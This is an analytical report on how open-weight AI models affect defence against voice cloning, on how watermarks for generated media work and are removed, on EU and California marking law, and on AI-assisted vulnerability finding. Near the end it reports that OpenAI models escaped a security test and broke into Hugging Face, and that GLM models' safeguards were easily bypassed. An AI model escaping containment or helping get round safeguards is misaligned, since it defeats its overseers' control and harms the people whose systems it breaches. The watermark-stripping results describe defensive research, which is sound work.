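Listening carefully is a poor defence against cloned voices. Players in Müller and Choong's study caught 71% of fakes overall, about the same as in a similar 2021 study, but they recognised only 64% of real recordings as real, down from 73%. They were also sitting at a screen, knew that about half the clips were fake, and could replay each one, while a parent frightened by a scam call has none of those advantages. Most institutions have therefore turned to measures that don't rely on people detecting fakes by listening.

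Some banks let customers log in by speaking a phrase, and one defence against cloned voices is to drop these logins. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested a leading voice-recognition system that wrongly accepted a different person only 0.01% of the time, and found that it accepted clones from all three cloning systems at high rates. The system was designed to tell people apart, and a good clone sounds like the right person. Banks don't need a model to drop voice logins, and the warning didn't depend on open weights either. In 2023 a Vice journalist got into his own Lloyds Bank account with a voice from ElevenLabs, and in 2024 OpenAI urged banks to phase out voice logins when it previewed Voice Engine.

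People can defend against cloned voices by calling back on a known number. If a supposed grandson or finance director calls with an urgent request, the recipient hangs up and rings the number already in their address book. The scammer usually doesn't control the real person's phone, so the quality of the clone stops mattering. A family password works in a similar way. The FTC gives the same call-back advice for fake toll messages, and it would have been sound long before AI. Calling back doesn't require open models, but people have to remember to do it under pressure, and scammers work hard to prevent that by demanding secrecy or insisting that the victim stay on the line.

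Delaying a payment gives the victim time to calm down and the bank time to ask questions. Since October 2024, British rules have allowed banks to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have good reason to suspect fraud. This works against every kind of scam, and open models did not contribute to it. The drawback is that some honest customers' payments arrive late.

**Authenticating the caller.** Phone companies in the United States use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to attach a digital signature to a call, which vouches for the caller's number but not the voice. Regulators required large carriers to use it in 2021, before the cloning models in the table above existed. Its reliability depends on the company that signs the call. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice, made with ElevenLabs, told them not to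 vote in the primary. The calls displayed a false number, but the carrier Lingo Telecom had given them the highest level of assurance.

A feature on Google's Pixel phones analyses calls as they happen and warns the user about patterns typical of scams, such as a caller who claims to be from a bank and asks for a transfer to keep money safe. It runs on the phone using Gemini Nano, a closed Google model. Because it detects suspicious requests rather than synthetic speech, better voice clones shouldn't make it less effective. A company without its own model could build something similar on an open language model, but an open voice generator wouldn't help.

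Open synthesisers help developers build cloned-voice detectors for call centres, because they are a cheap source of training examples and of components for generating more. Microsoft's results suggest that a company can do without them if it can buy or borrow closed ones. A detector that misses between an eighth and a quarter of cloned voices can reasonably prompt an extra security question, but it shouldn't decide alone whether to release someone's savings. Because fraudulent calls are rare, many of its alarms will also be false.

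In late 2023 the FTC also launched a Voice Cloning Challenge to attract new ideas, and in April 2024 it named four winners, which relied on open models to different degrees. AI Detect and the security company Pindrop proposed software to recognise synthetic speech. Open synthesisers are useful for this but not essential. Pindrop's current detector classified 95% of the clips correctly in the Podonos test and flagged 6% of the real ones as synthetic.

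DeFake, from a researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, adds small distortions to a recording before its owner posts it, so that cloning software produces the wrong voice. It is the audio counterpart of PhotoGuard and has the same weaknesses. Because it also needs a model's weights, it is the clearest case of a defence against voice cloning that benefits from open release.

OriginStory takes the opposite approach and is meant to prove that a voice is real. Its microphone has extra sensors that pick up physical signs of a person speaking, and it marks the recording as human at the moment of capture. Honest callers need new hardware for this, but it doesn't require access to any voice generator.

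## Can a watermark survive when anyone can change the generator?

OriginStory marks real speech as real, whereas a watermark usually marks a generator's output as synthetic. Ordinary detectors rely on traces that a generator leaves by accident, and those may change with its next version. A watermark reader looks for a signal that its makers chose, so they can calculate how often it will raise a false alarm. The company behind a closed model can add the signal to every customer's output, but people who run an open model decide for themselves whether to add it.

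### Where the mark sits

The simplest method is to mark the finished picture. Software changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice, in a pattern that a matching program can read. The code released with Stable Diffusion in 2022 did this by passing each picture to a separate watermarking library. Users could remove that step and get the same picture without the mark.

In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) built the watermark into the generator's decoder, so there is no separate watermarking step for a user to skip. They first trained two networks together, one that hides a string of bits in a picture and one that reads the string back, even if the picture has been changed somewhat. They then kept only the reader and retrained the decoder until the reader found the same chosen string in every picture the decoder produced.

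To check a picture, software counts how many bits match the chosen string. An unmarked picture should match about 24 bits of a 48-bit string. If each bit behaves like a coin toss, it will match 41 or more only about three times in ten million. The software can therefore tolerate seven damaged bits and still almost never flag a real photograph.

Tree-Ring, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts a watermark in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. The mark is a pattern of rings hidden in the noise's frequencies, and it influences the whole image rather than being added afterwards. To detect it, software runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the starting noise, which requires the model's weights or those of a similar model. Open weights therefore help people check for the mark, but they also make it optional, because anyone running the model can start from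 ordinary noise instead.

Developers can also watermark the training pictures. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) cites earlier work in which such marks carried over into the pictures the trained model generated. As with Stable Signature, the mark is then in the model's weights, so a user who wants to get rid of it has to change the model.

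### Counting green words

A text watermark influences which words the model picks. In the best-known method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses a key and the preceding word to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each new word. It then makes the model more likely to choose green words. Readers are unlikely to notice, because the lists look random and most sentences could continue in several ways.

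Someone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green words in a passage. If γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, T is the number of words in the passage and g is the number of green ones, the test is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The top line is the number of green words beyond what chance would give, and the bottom line is the typical size of chance variation. Take a passage of 200 words, of which 130 are green, with half the vocabulary on the green list. Unmarked text would have about 100 green words, give or take seven, so

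z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

Only about one unmarked passage in 90,000 would score that high. In a passage of only 50 words with the same share of green words, z falls to 2.1, which about one unmarked passage in 60 would reach.

The nudge happens in the sampler, the code that picks each word from the model's probabilities. A closed developer runs the sampler on its own servers and can mark every reply. Such marking is only now becoming common. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Anthropic set out in August 2026 how it would mark the text of its closed model Claude. With an open model, users run the sampler themselves, and an ordinary sampler adds no mark.

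### Training the mark into the weights

One clear advantage of a watermark in the model's weights is that people who never think about watermarks will keep it. It may also survive the most common kind of customisation. The celebrity variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted typically come from retraining the part of the model that removes noise. This doesn't change the decoder, which is where Stable Signature puts its mark.

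*Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024) reports that people who have the weights can deliberately remove the watermark from the model itself. Only one person has to succeed, because they can then share the unmarked model with everyone else.

For text, researchers can train a language model to imitate its own watermarked output until it favours green words even with an ordinary sampler. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested marks for open language models against changes users commonly make, and found that current marks are not durable. Quantization, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, did little harm. That makes sense, since quantization is meant to preserve the model's behaviour. Retraining is meant to change that behaviour, so it can also change the preference for green words.

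*OpenStamp* (2026) tests whether retraining can remove this kind of mark from a marked version of Meta's Llama-2-7B, using up to about 60 million tokens (words or pieces of words). That is around 0.003% of the text Meta used to train the original, so an attacker could easily afford it. *OpenStamp* also cites a 2025 finding that when a user trains a model to follow instructions, without trying to remove the mark, the mark can stay strong in general text but weaken in replies to instructions, which are most of what people want from a chatbot.

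Even partial fading makes a watermark much harder to detect in short texts. If retraining lowers the share of green words from 65% to 55%, a 200-word passage has 110 green words, and z drops from 4.2 to 1.4. About one unmarked passage in 13 would score at least that high. Matching the original level of confidence would require a passage of 1,800 words, far longer than most posts, emails or reviews.

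### Open watermarking tools

A company can release watermarking software without releasing the generator whose output it marks. Google released the code for SynthID-Text, which marks text by influencing word choice, in 2024 but kept its Gemini models closed. Meta's AudioSeal, also from 2024, pairs a network that adds a faint signal to speech with one that checks for the signal moment by moment, so it can pick out a cloned sentence inside a genuine recording. Meta has since released similar tools for pictures and video. Advocates of openness sometimes point to such releases, which support open defensive tools but are not evidence for releasing the generators.

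Open watermarking tools help small companies add a mark without inventing one, and they let outsiders check who is using it. Rijsbosch and colleagues found invisible watermarks in six image services that hadn't disclosed them. They could do this only because the software that reads those watermarks was public. They couldn't do the same for Meta's own image generator because Meta hadn't shared the software that reads its mark. According to Reinisch's *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026), Meta has since launched a research demo that checks whether a picture came from Meta AI.

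Anyone trying to defeat the mark can use a public reader to check whether they have succeeded. Someone who can add the mark can also discredit a genuine photograph by marking it. SynthID-Text reduces both risks because each operator chooses secret keys, which the published code doesn't reveal.

### How marks fared in tests

Open models most clearly helped by letting researchers find out how weak many watermarks were. Zhao and colleagues showed in 2023 that a generative model can redraw a marked picture so that it looks the same but no longer carries the mark. On RivaGAN, a watermark that had resisted ordinary distortions almost completely, this removed the mark from 93% to 99% of pictures. The attack works because an invisible mark consists of details people don't notice, and a good image model can replace those details while reproducing everything people do notice. Marks such as Tree-Ring,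 which affect the content of the picture, are harder to remove this way.

"Erasing the Invisible", a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, tested the same weakness on a larger scale. Entrants knew which kind of watermark they faced in one track but not in the other. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025), from the team that won both tracks, concludes that determined attackers can strip marks of fundamentally different designs while keeping the pictures looking good. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) describes the entry that came fifth out of 65. That entry removed the mark from all 150 test pictures, even though StegaStamp was designed to survive printing and photographing.

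These were specialists trying to win a contest. Most people who pass on a fake won't go that far, so a mark that survives cropping and compression can still be useful against them. But being able to experiment freely had a real benefit, because the results came before marking became a legal duty in Europe and California. According to the European Union's voluntary code on marking, published in June 2026, no single technique is good enough for most content.

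The same experiments also show that an abuser can use an open image model to strip the watermark from a picture made with a closed one. So once capable open models are available, a closed developer can't fully protect its watermarks, even if it marks all its output and keeps its own weights private.

### How many generators mark their output

Besides watermarks, developers can mark a picture through its metadata, the information stored in the file alongside the image. Ordinary metadata is easy to edit. C2PA, a standard from an industry group, adds a digital signature. The issuer computes a short digest of the content and signs it with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that nobody has altered the content or the record since. The signature reveals tampering, but anyone can still delete the metadata, and social networks often do so automatically.

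Rijsbosch and colleagues looked for both kinds of mark in 50 popular image services around the start of 2025. They made at least two pictures with each service and searched for signs of a mark in the files, the documentation and any public code. Only 19 services used a mark, and five of those marked only some of their pictures.

| How the service gets its model | Services tested | With a machine-readable mark |
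|---|---|---|
| Developer's own model in its own app | 10 | 8 |
| Another developer's model, through a paid interface | 15 | 6 |
| Models and apps hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| Another developer's model, under the service's own name | 15 | 3 |

Twelve services used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark; one of these used both. Six relied on ordinary metadata alone, the weakest option. The team could have missed private watermarks that have no public reader, and may have lost some metadata when saving pictures from services without a download button. The large services probably make far more pictures than the small ones, so the share of pictures with a mark may have been well above 38%.

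Pictures from DreamStudio, Stability AI's own service, carried an invisible watermark. The team found no watermark in pictures from three of the company's open models, made through the standard panels on their Hugging Face pages, or in pictures from two Flux models on the same site. The developers had watermarking software and used it in some of their products, but releasing a model's weights did not ensure that its pictures would be marked.

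Companies have made many promises since then. The European Commission counted about 190 signatories to the EU code by the end of July 2026, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs, which makes Flux. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* also lists OpenAI. Massin's *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026) reports that Google has also been working with outside companies, including OpenAI, NVIDIA and ElevenLabs. It will take another count like the one in 2025 to establish whether the promises have changed the proportion of services that mark their output.

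### Marking duties in Europe

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and to give people a way to check for the mark. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

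For open releases, the duty to mark output depends on whether the developer publishes a system or only a model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an image app must mark its output even if its code is open source. A developer who publishes only the weights, for others to build on, has no such duty, although the Commission encourages marking at that stage too. A company that retrains someone else's system and offers it under its own name must mark the output.

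People who make deepfakes for purely personal, non-professional reasons don't have to label them, even if they post them on social media. So when someone downloads bare weights and makes deepfakes at home, it seems the Act may not require anyone to mark them. A mark would help detectors most in this situation, which regulators would also find hardest to police.

The first draft of the code suggested that developers of open-weight models should build marks into the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. The final version, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), only encourages model-level marking. Companies normally have to ban users from removing metadata marks, but those that use open licences need only mention good practice in their documentation. The softer rule is probably realistic, because trained-in marks survive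 retraining poorly. The Act itself requires marks to be robust only as far as technically feasible.

For most pictures, audio and video, signatories must use at least two layers: signed metadata and an invisible watermark. They must also test whether attackers can remove a mark or copy it onto other content. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only in passages longer than 200 tokens. That limit is consistent with how green-word counts work, since they give weak evidence for short passages. Signatories may let only verified experts use their tools for detecting text watermarks, because the results can mislead.

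Technical work is lagging behind the law. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark readers work together, so that a journalist can check a suspicious picture without trying every company's tool. On 2 December the EU was still drafting common standards, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The first fully set up national enforcement office had opened in Poland only five weeks earlier.

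Marking does little for the victims of sexual deepfakes. A separate EU ban, which also took effect on 2 December, covers AI systems that produce child abuse imagery or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The Commission's guidelines confirm that labelling an illegal image doesn't make it legal.

### Marking duties in California

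California's rules also took effect on 2 August 2026. They cover services with more than a million monthly users, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). These services must put a hidden mark in AI-made pictures, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free tool for checking. The rules don't cover text.

The next stage, under a law called AB 853, applies to open models more directly than anything in the EU. From 1 January 2027, a site that lets Californians download a generator's code or weights must not knowingly offer one that doesn't add the required marks, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. The rule targets hosting sites, where enforcement also made a difference to image abuse. Its effect will depend largely on whether a model complies if its mark comes from an optional step in the accompanying code. If such a model complies, the rule will change little,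 because users can skip the step. Otherwise, hosting sites will have a strong reason to demand marks in the weights, even though those marks aren't very durable. Either way, copies already downloaded will keep working without a mark.

### Marking honest content

Supporters of watermarking reasonably reply that a watermark can be worth having even if a determined person can avoid it. Most people who generate pictures aren't trying to deceive anyone, and a watermark lets platforms label their pictures automatically. It also lets AI developers keep synthetic material out of their training data. Some abusers are also careless and will use a popular hosted service without thinking about watermarks.

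Watermarks are less useful for judging pictures that have no mark. Suppose 20 of every 100 pictures on a platform are AI-made. If 38% of those carry a mark, about 92 pictures are left without one, and 13% of them are AI-made. If 90% carry a mark, the share of unmarked pictures that are AI-made falls to about 2%. That is a big improvement for judging a typical unmarked picture, but it is less reassuring in a possible fraud, because people who want to deceive are the most likely to leave marks out. Widespread marking could even help them if the public starts to assume that anything without a label is real. Detectors are still needed to catch unmarked fakes, and they have trouble keeping up with generators.

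Signing real photographs avoids that difficulty because it doesn't depend on cooperation from people who make fakes. A camera can sign each picture when it is taken, and a newspaper can show readers that the picture hasn't changed since. From 2028, *California Assembly Bill 853* requires manufacturers to let users of new cameras sold in the state add a hidden mark of origin. From 2027, large platforms there must check uploads for standard provenance data, which should give them less reason to throw it away.

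Open generators have little effect on this defence, but they are poorly suited to signing their own output. A signature is only as trustworthy as its key is secret, and a program running on someone's own computer can't reliably hide a key from that person. The EU code makes an exception to its rules on protecting keys for this reason, so a signature from a locally run generator may prove very little about where a picture came from.

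## Have open models helped defenders find and fix software flaws?

Defenders use open image and voice generators mostly as a source of examples. In software security, an open model can do the defensive work itself by reading a program, pointing out mistakes and proposing corrections. The companies behind the 2026 open letter had this use in mind, and it is where the argument for open release is most likely to hold.

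### From a flaw to a fix

A security flaw is a mistake that lets someone make a program do what its owner didn't intend. For example, a website might show each customer's record at an address ending in that customer's number. If the code fetches the record without checking who is asking, any logged-in customer can change the number and read someone else's details. Programmers call this an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. It is hard to spot because the code is only missing a check and contains nothing dangerous.

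Before a flaw can be fixed, someone has to find a candidate, either by reading the code or by feeding the program odd inputs until it crashes, and then confirm that it is real and that it matters. *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that supports cloud software, gives the example of a program that only an administrator can run. A report that its user can take an administrator's actions doesn't describe a flaw, because that user is already an administrator.

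The finder then reports the flaw, usually in private, to the maintainers, the people who look after the software. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes sending sensitive findings to the affected project's security list, where the project's committee decides what they mean and fixes them on its own schedule. The maintainers write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything else and publish a new version, but users are still exposed until they install it.

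Attackers search for flaws in the same way, so a model that is good at searching helps both sides. An attacker then needs only one flaw that works against one target, while a defender has to fix as many as possible and depends on other people for most of the remaining steps. However, one fix protects everybody who installs it. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, quotes Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace as saying that many organisations were already finding flaws faster than they could repair them, and that AI is making the imbalance worse.

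How much defenders gain from searching also depends on whether separate searches find the same flaws. In April 2026, Jacob Bachmeyer argued on an open-source security mailing list that people who ask models similar questions will get similar answers, so maintainers should treat any flaw found by a model as already public. Lang (2026), who works at the software company Red Hat, replied in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that duplicate reports supported this. If they are right, a defender who searches first and fixes quickly removes the flaws that an attacker with the same model would find, but gains much less if the fixes are slow.

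### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Much of the 2026 debate centred on two Chinese models. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. The model has about 750 billion parameters but uses only about 40 billion for each token, which makes it cheap to run for its size. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. CAISI rated it equal in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier.

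Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners worked with it, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement comes from further training. The card gives these scores:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
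|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (share of known flaws triggered) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved in two hours, of 869) | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitBench (score out of 100) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

CyberGym is the test closest to defensive work, but it doesn't measure the discovery of new flaws. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, explains that a model has to produce an input that triggers a known bug. One older model succeeded 3% of the time when given the least information about the bug and 17% when given the most.

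The other two tests measure exploitation, which means turning a flaw into a working attack, and GLM-5.3 improved far more on them than on CyberGym. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had rewarded the model for finding flaws but hadn't intended such a large gain in building exploits. Defenders can use that skill to prove that a flaw is serious, but attackers can use it directly. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* that Anthropic's tests put GLM-5.3 close to the company's restricted Claude Mythos Preview at exploitation and found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to bypass.

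### Thousands of findings, few known fixes

Z.ai says its GLM models found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including widely used ones such as the Linux kernel. It rated 107 of the flaws critical and 990 high. It listed them in a public register, *披露账本* ("disclosure ledger"), which it opened on the day it announced GLM-5.3.

Other organisations did much of the work. noze counted 1,364 of the findings, or 56%, under the name of the security company Clouditera. Laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities submitted another 537, and the security company nsfocus submitted 205. noze reasonably concludes that the findings came from a disclosure programme rather than a model working alone.

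The dates also limit what the ledger can show about open release, because all 2,436 entries were there two weeks before anyone could download GLM-5.3. Partners may have used GLM-5.2 or earlier open models, but they could equally have used Z.ai's own service, and the overall figures don't separate the two. OpenVuln, which Z.ai launched alongside the new model, is also a service. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that it scans code repositories with GLM-5.3. A maintainer who uses OpenVuln benefits from Z.ai's generosity and doesn't need the weights, though anyone with the weights could set up a competing service.

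The ledger's overview doesn't count fixes. It lists 53 of the flaws, about 2%, as public at launch and 2,383 as still secret. Maintainers may have fixed some of the secret flaws without announcing it, so the number of repairs is unknown, and how many reached users is even less clear.

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws found with its closed Claude models in 680 open-source projects, but knew of fixes for only 629, or about one in eight. Humans had already reviewed these flaws. If the GLM findings were fixed at the same rate, maintainers would have fixed about 300 of them, but nobody has published evidence that they did.

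### Semgrep's test

The best-known test of what the weights themselves can do comes from Semgrep, which sells software for finding flaws. *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reports how well several models found IDOR flaws that Semgrep already knew about in real open-source applications. Semgrep scored the models by F1, which penalises both missed flaws and false alarms.

Semgrep varied both the model and the harness, the software that selects code for the model and processes its answers. Semgrep's own harness lists an application's entry points and directs the model to them. The open models had only a simple harness and a prompt that described IDOR flaws and suggested how to look for them.

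| Model | Harness | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Semgrep's own | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Semgrep's own | 53% |
| GLM-5.2 | Simple | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.8/4.7 | Claude Code | 28% |
| MiniMax M3 (open) | Simple | 23% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code (open) | Simple | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's | 20% |

Semgrep reported that GLM-5.2 beat Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by 39% to 32%. The 32% appears to be an average of two Claude Code results, and GLM-5.2 led the better one by only two points. Semgrep ran the test once, on one kind of flaw. *Alert* announced that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos, but Semgrep hadn't tested Mythos.

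The harness, the software around the model, made a bigger difference than whether the model was open or closed. GPT-5.5's score tripled when it ran in Semgrep's harness. A defender with an ordinary model and a good harness may therefore do better than one with the best model and only a prompt. GLM-5.2's main advantage was its price, about 17 cents for each flaw found.

Semgrep's later check, *Grounded or Gamed?*, makes all the scores look less impressive. The company ran each model five times on one repository with 27 known flaws. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 each found 14% of them, or about four, in an average scan. Over all five scans, GLM-5.2 found six different flaws and Opus 4.8 found four, so the open model's results varied more and repeating its scan was more useful.

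That variation complicates Bachmeyer's argument. Suppose a defender and an attacker each find four of 27 flaws. If models always find the same four, the defender can fix everything the attacker will discover. If each finds four at random, the attacker will find, on average, more than three that the defender missed. Opus 4.8's repeated scans were close to the first case, and GLM-5.2's fell between the two. One repository is too little evidence to settle the question, but a single clean scan clearly doesn't show that a program is safe.

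Semgrep's follow-up, *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, puts GLM-5.3's cost at about a seventh of Opus 4.8's, with some unexplained variation between runs. The leading closed models at the time, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, still found more flaws than GLM-5.3.

### Open tools that run on closed models

Advocates of openness also point to the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025 with systems that found and repaired flaws without human help. Together, the systems found 54 of 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and correctly patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. The contest's rules required the finalists to publish their systems, so others can now use and adapt them.

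The teams published the code that directs the work, which is a kind of harness. In the contest, that code relied mainly on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had donated usage credits. The contest is good evidence that open-source tools help defenders, and that AI can help fix flaws as well as find them. It provides little evidence about open weights, because closed models did most of the reasoning.

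The same arrangement is common in everyday tools. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes an open-source scanner, but running it as described requires a paid licence for GitHub Copilot, the company's AI assistant. An open harness makes it easier to switch to an open model later, and Semgrep's results suggest that switching could save money with little loss of accuracy.

### Who gains most from having the weights

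A large company can buy access to the best closed models and may qualify for restricted programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Open weights matter more to defenders who can't do either, such as a volunteer maintaining a small project who may have no budget for scanning and may never be invited to a vetted programme. Cheap scans are valuable to that volunteer, but open weights aren't the only way to get them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a service that lets open-source projects have their code scanned by the company's strongest closed models for free.

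Some organisations can't use even free scanning services because secrecy rules, contracts or laws on sending data abroad prevent them from sharing their code. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* tested a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on a Mac laptop, and no source code left the machine. On a financial app and a voting app, it produced about as many findings as much larger cloud models, including some that the larger models had missed. The findings may not have been equally accurate, though, and SRLabs says the small model needed the right software around it. SRLabs also found that local models work best alongside leading cloud models, which can help without seeing the source code. But a closed model can't read the code unless the customer sends it out or the developer installs the model on the customer's machines. As noze points out, these organisations also couldn't use GLM-5.3 on their code during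 the two weeks when it was available only through a service.

### The Hugging Face breach

The clearest case of open weights helping a defender involved responding to an attack rather than searching for software flaws. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset let the intruder run code on one machine, steal credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

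The company's responders first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions with leading closed models through commercial services. Safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the models couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The responders then switched to GLM-5.2 on their own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, trace the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys in hours, instead of the days such work usually takes. The credentials in the log also never left the company's systems.

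The intruder turned out to be a set of OpenAI's models that had escaped from a security test, according to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*. An open model therefore helped to investigate damage done by a closed developer's models. Tech Trenches adds that the responders used it to reproduce the intruder's method of encoding data, and recovered about four times as many leaked secrets as their first automated scan had.

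Hugging Face has an interest in promoting open models, but its account is specific and first-hand. The company says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on closed models, and advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before they need it. That advice is harder for other organisations to follow. Tech Trenches points out that Hugging Face owns the chips and employs people who run large models for a living, while most organisations would struggle to set one up in the middle of a breach.

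Closed models don't refuse all defensive work, either. In *Beyond Success Rate*, a comparison of models on security exercises, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at attack exercises but only five of 93 attempts to investigate an intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of the attack attempts and none of the investigations. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol's success rate on the attack exercises rose from 9% to 87%, though other things had also changed. Refusals therefore seem to be a problem mainly for defenders who handle live attack code and haven't arranged special access.

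### Does cheap computation favour attackers?

Open models make computation cheaper for both attackers and defenders, so it matters which side can do more with it. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) compared the two in *Beyond Success Rate*. For attack, they used Cybench, a set of 39 puzzles in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden code. For defence, they used 31 questions about two intrusions at a fictional company, which a model answers by searching the company's logs. They then worked out how each model would have scored if they had stopped it at 80 cents per puzzle or question instead of letting it spend up to $2.10.

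| Model | Attack, 80 cents | Attack, full budget | Investigation, 80 cents | Investigation, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash (open) | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that models get better at attack tasks with more computation but don't improve in the same way at investigation. On attack puzzles, extra computation gives a model more attempts and more chances to recover from a false start. During an investigation, the model often uses it to run more searches after already missing the crucial record.

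Their explanation is plausible, but the results only partly support it. GPT-5.5 did the opposite, gaining more in investigation than in attack. A model that already scores over 90% has little room to improve, which could explain both GPT-5.5's small gain in attack and Opus 4.8's small gain in investigation. DeepSeek v4 Flash is the best test of the three because it had plenty of room to improve in both, and it gained ten points in attack and none in investigation. When Kassianik and colleagues doubled its investigation budget to $4.20 in a new run, its score rose by less than a point.

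Another weakness of the investigation questions is that they have been public since 2017. With no access to the logs, Opus 4.8 still earned 50% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 55%, presumably in part from memory. Recalling an answer costs almost nothing, so such questions would make extra spending look less useful than it is in a real investigation. Kassianik and colleagues present their conclusion as a lesson about how to design tests and don't claim it settles how ready such models are for real security teams.

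The study covers the investigation of intrusions, which is only one part of defence, so it does not establish that cheap computation benefits attackers more, as Tech Trenches claims. Attackers and defenders do the same work when they search for flaws, and more computation helps with that, as GLM-5.2's repeated scans of Semgrep's repository showed. Cheap computation helps defenders least with work that depends on judgement or on other people, and repairing flaws depends on both.

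Despite its low price, GLM-5.2 scored only 68% on the investigation questions, compared with 94% for Opus 4.8 and 81% for GPT-5.5. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, the security company Graphistry was more favourable after running its own test, and called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for work close to the frontier. The article also reports that people on Russian-language hacking forums were already discussing how easily they could get round the model's safeguards.

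### The burden on maintainers

However easy it becomes to find flaws, a person usually still has to read the report. Early AI-written reports mostly wasted that person's time. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, complained in July 2025 of "death by a thousand slops". About a fifth of the security reports curl had received that year were worthless AI text, and only about one report in 20 described a real flaw. Each report took the time of three or four of the security team's seven members, sometimes for hours.

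The quality of reports has since improved. Anthropic contrasts the "mostly slop" of 2025 with the good reports that maintainers now receive from people using language models. Anthropic sells such models, but maintainers' own complaints have also shifted from nonsense reports to the number of reports. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), who coordinates security reports for several large projects, described processes "bursting at the seams" and doubted that it was still worth handling AI-found flaws in secret. In May, Alan Coopersmith of Oracle listed other maintainers, including those of the Linux kernel and of three programs that translate internet addresses, who were receiving similarly large numbers of reports and seemed to agree.

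Correct reports can also be of little value. CNCF describes a sharp increase in reports of minor problems that pose little or no risk but can each take hours or days to evaluate. A scan that costs a few cents can therefore use up a day of a volunteer's time. Apache tries to avoid this by ranking findings by how people use the software, so that volunteers don't spend time on severe flaws in code nobody runs.

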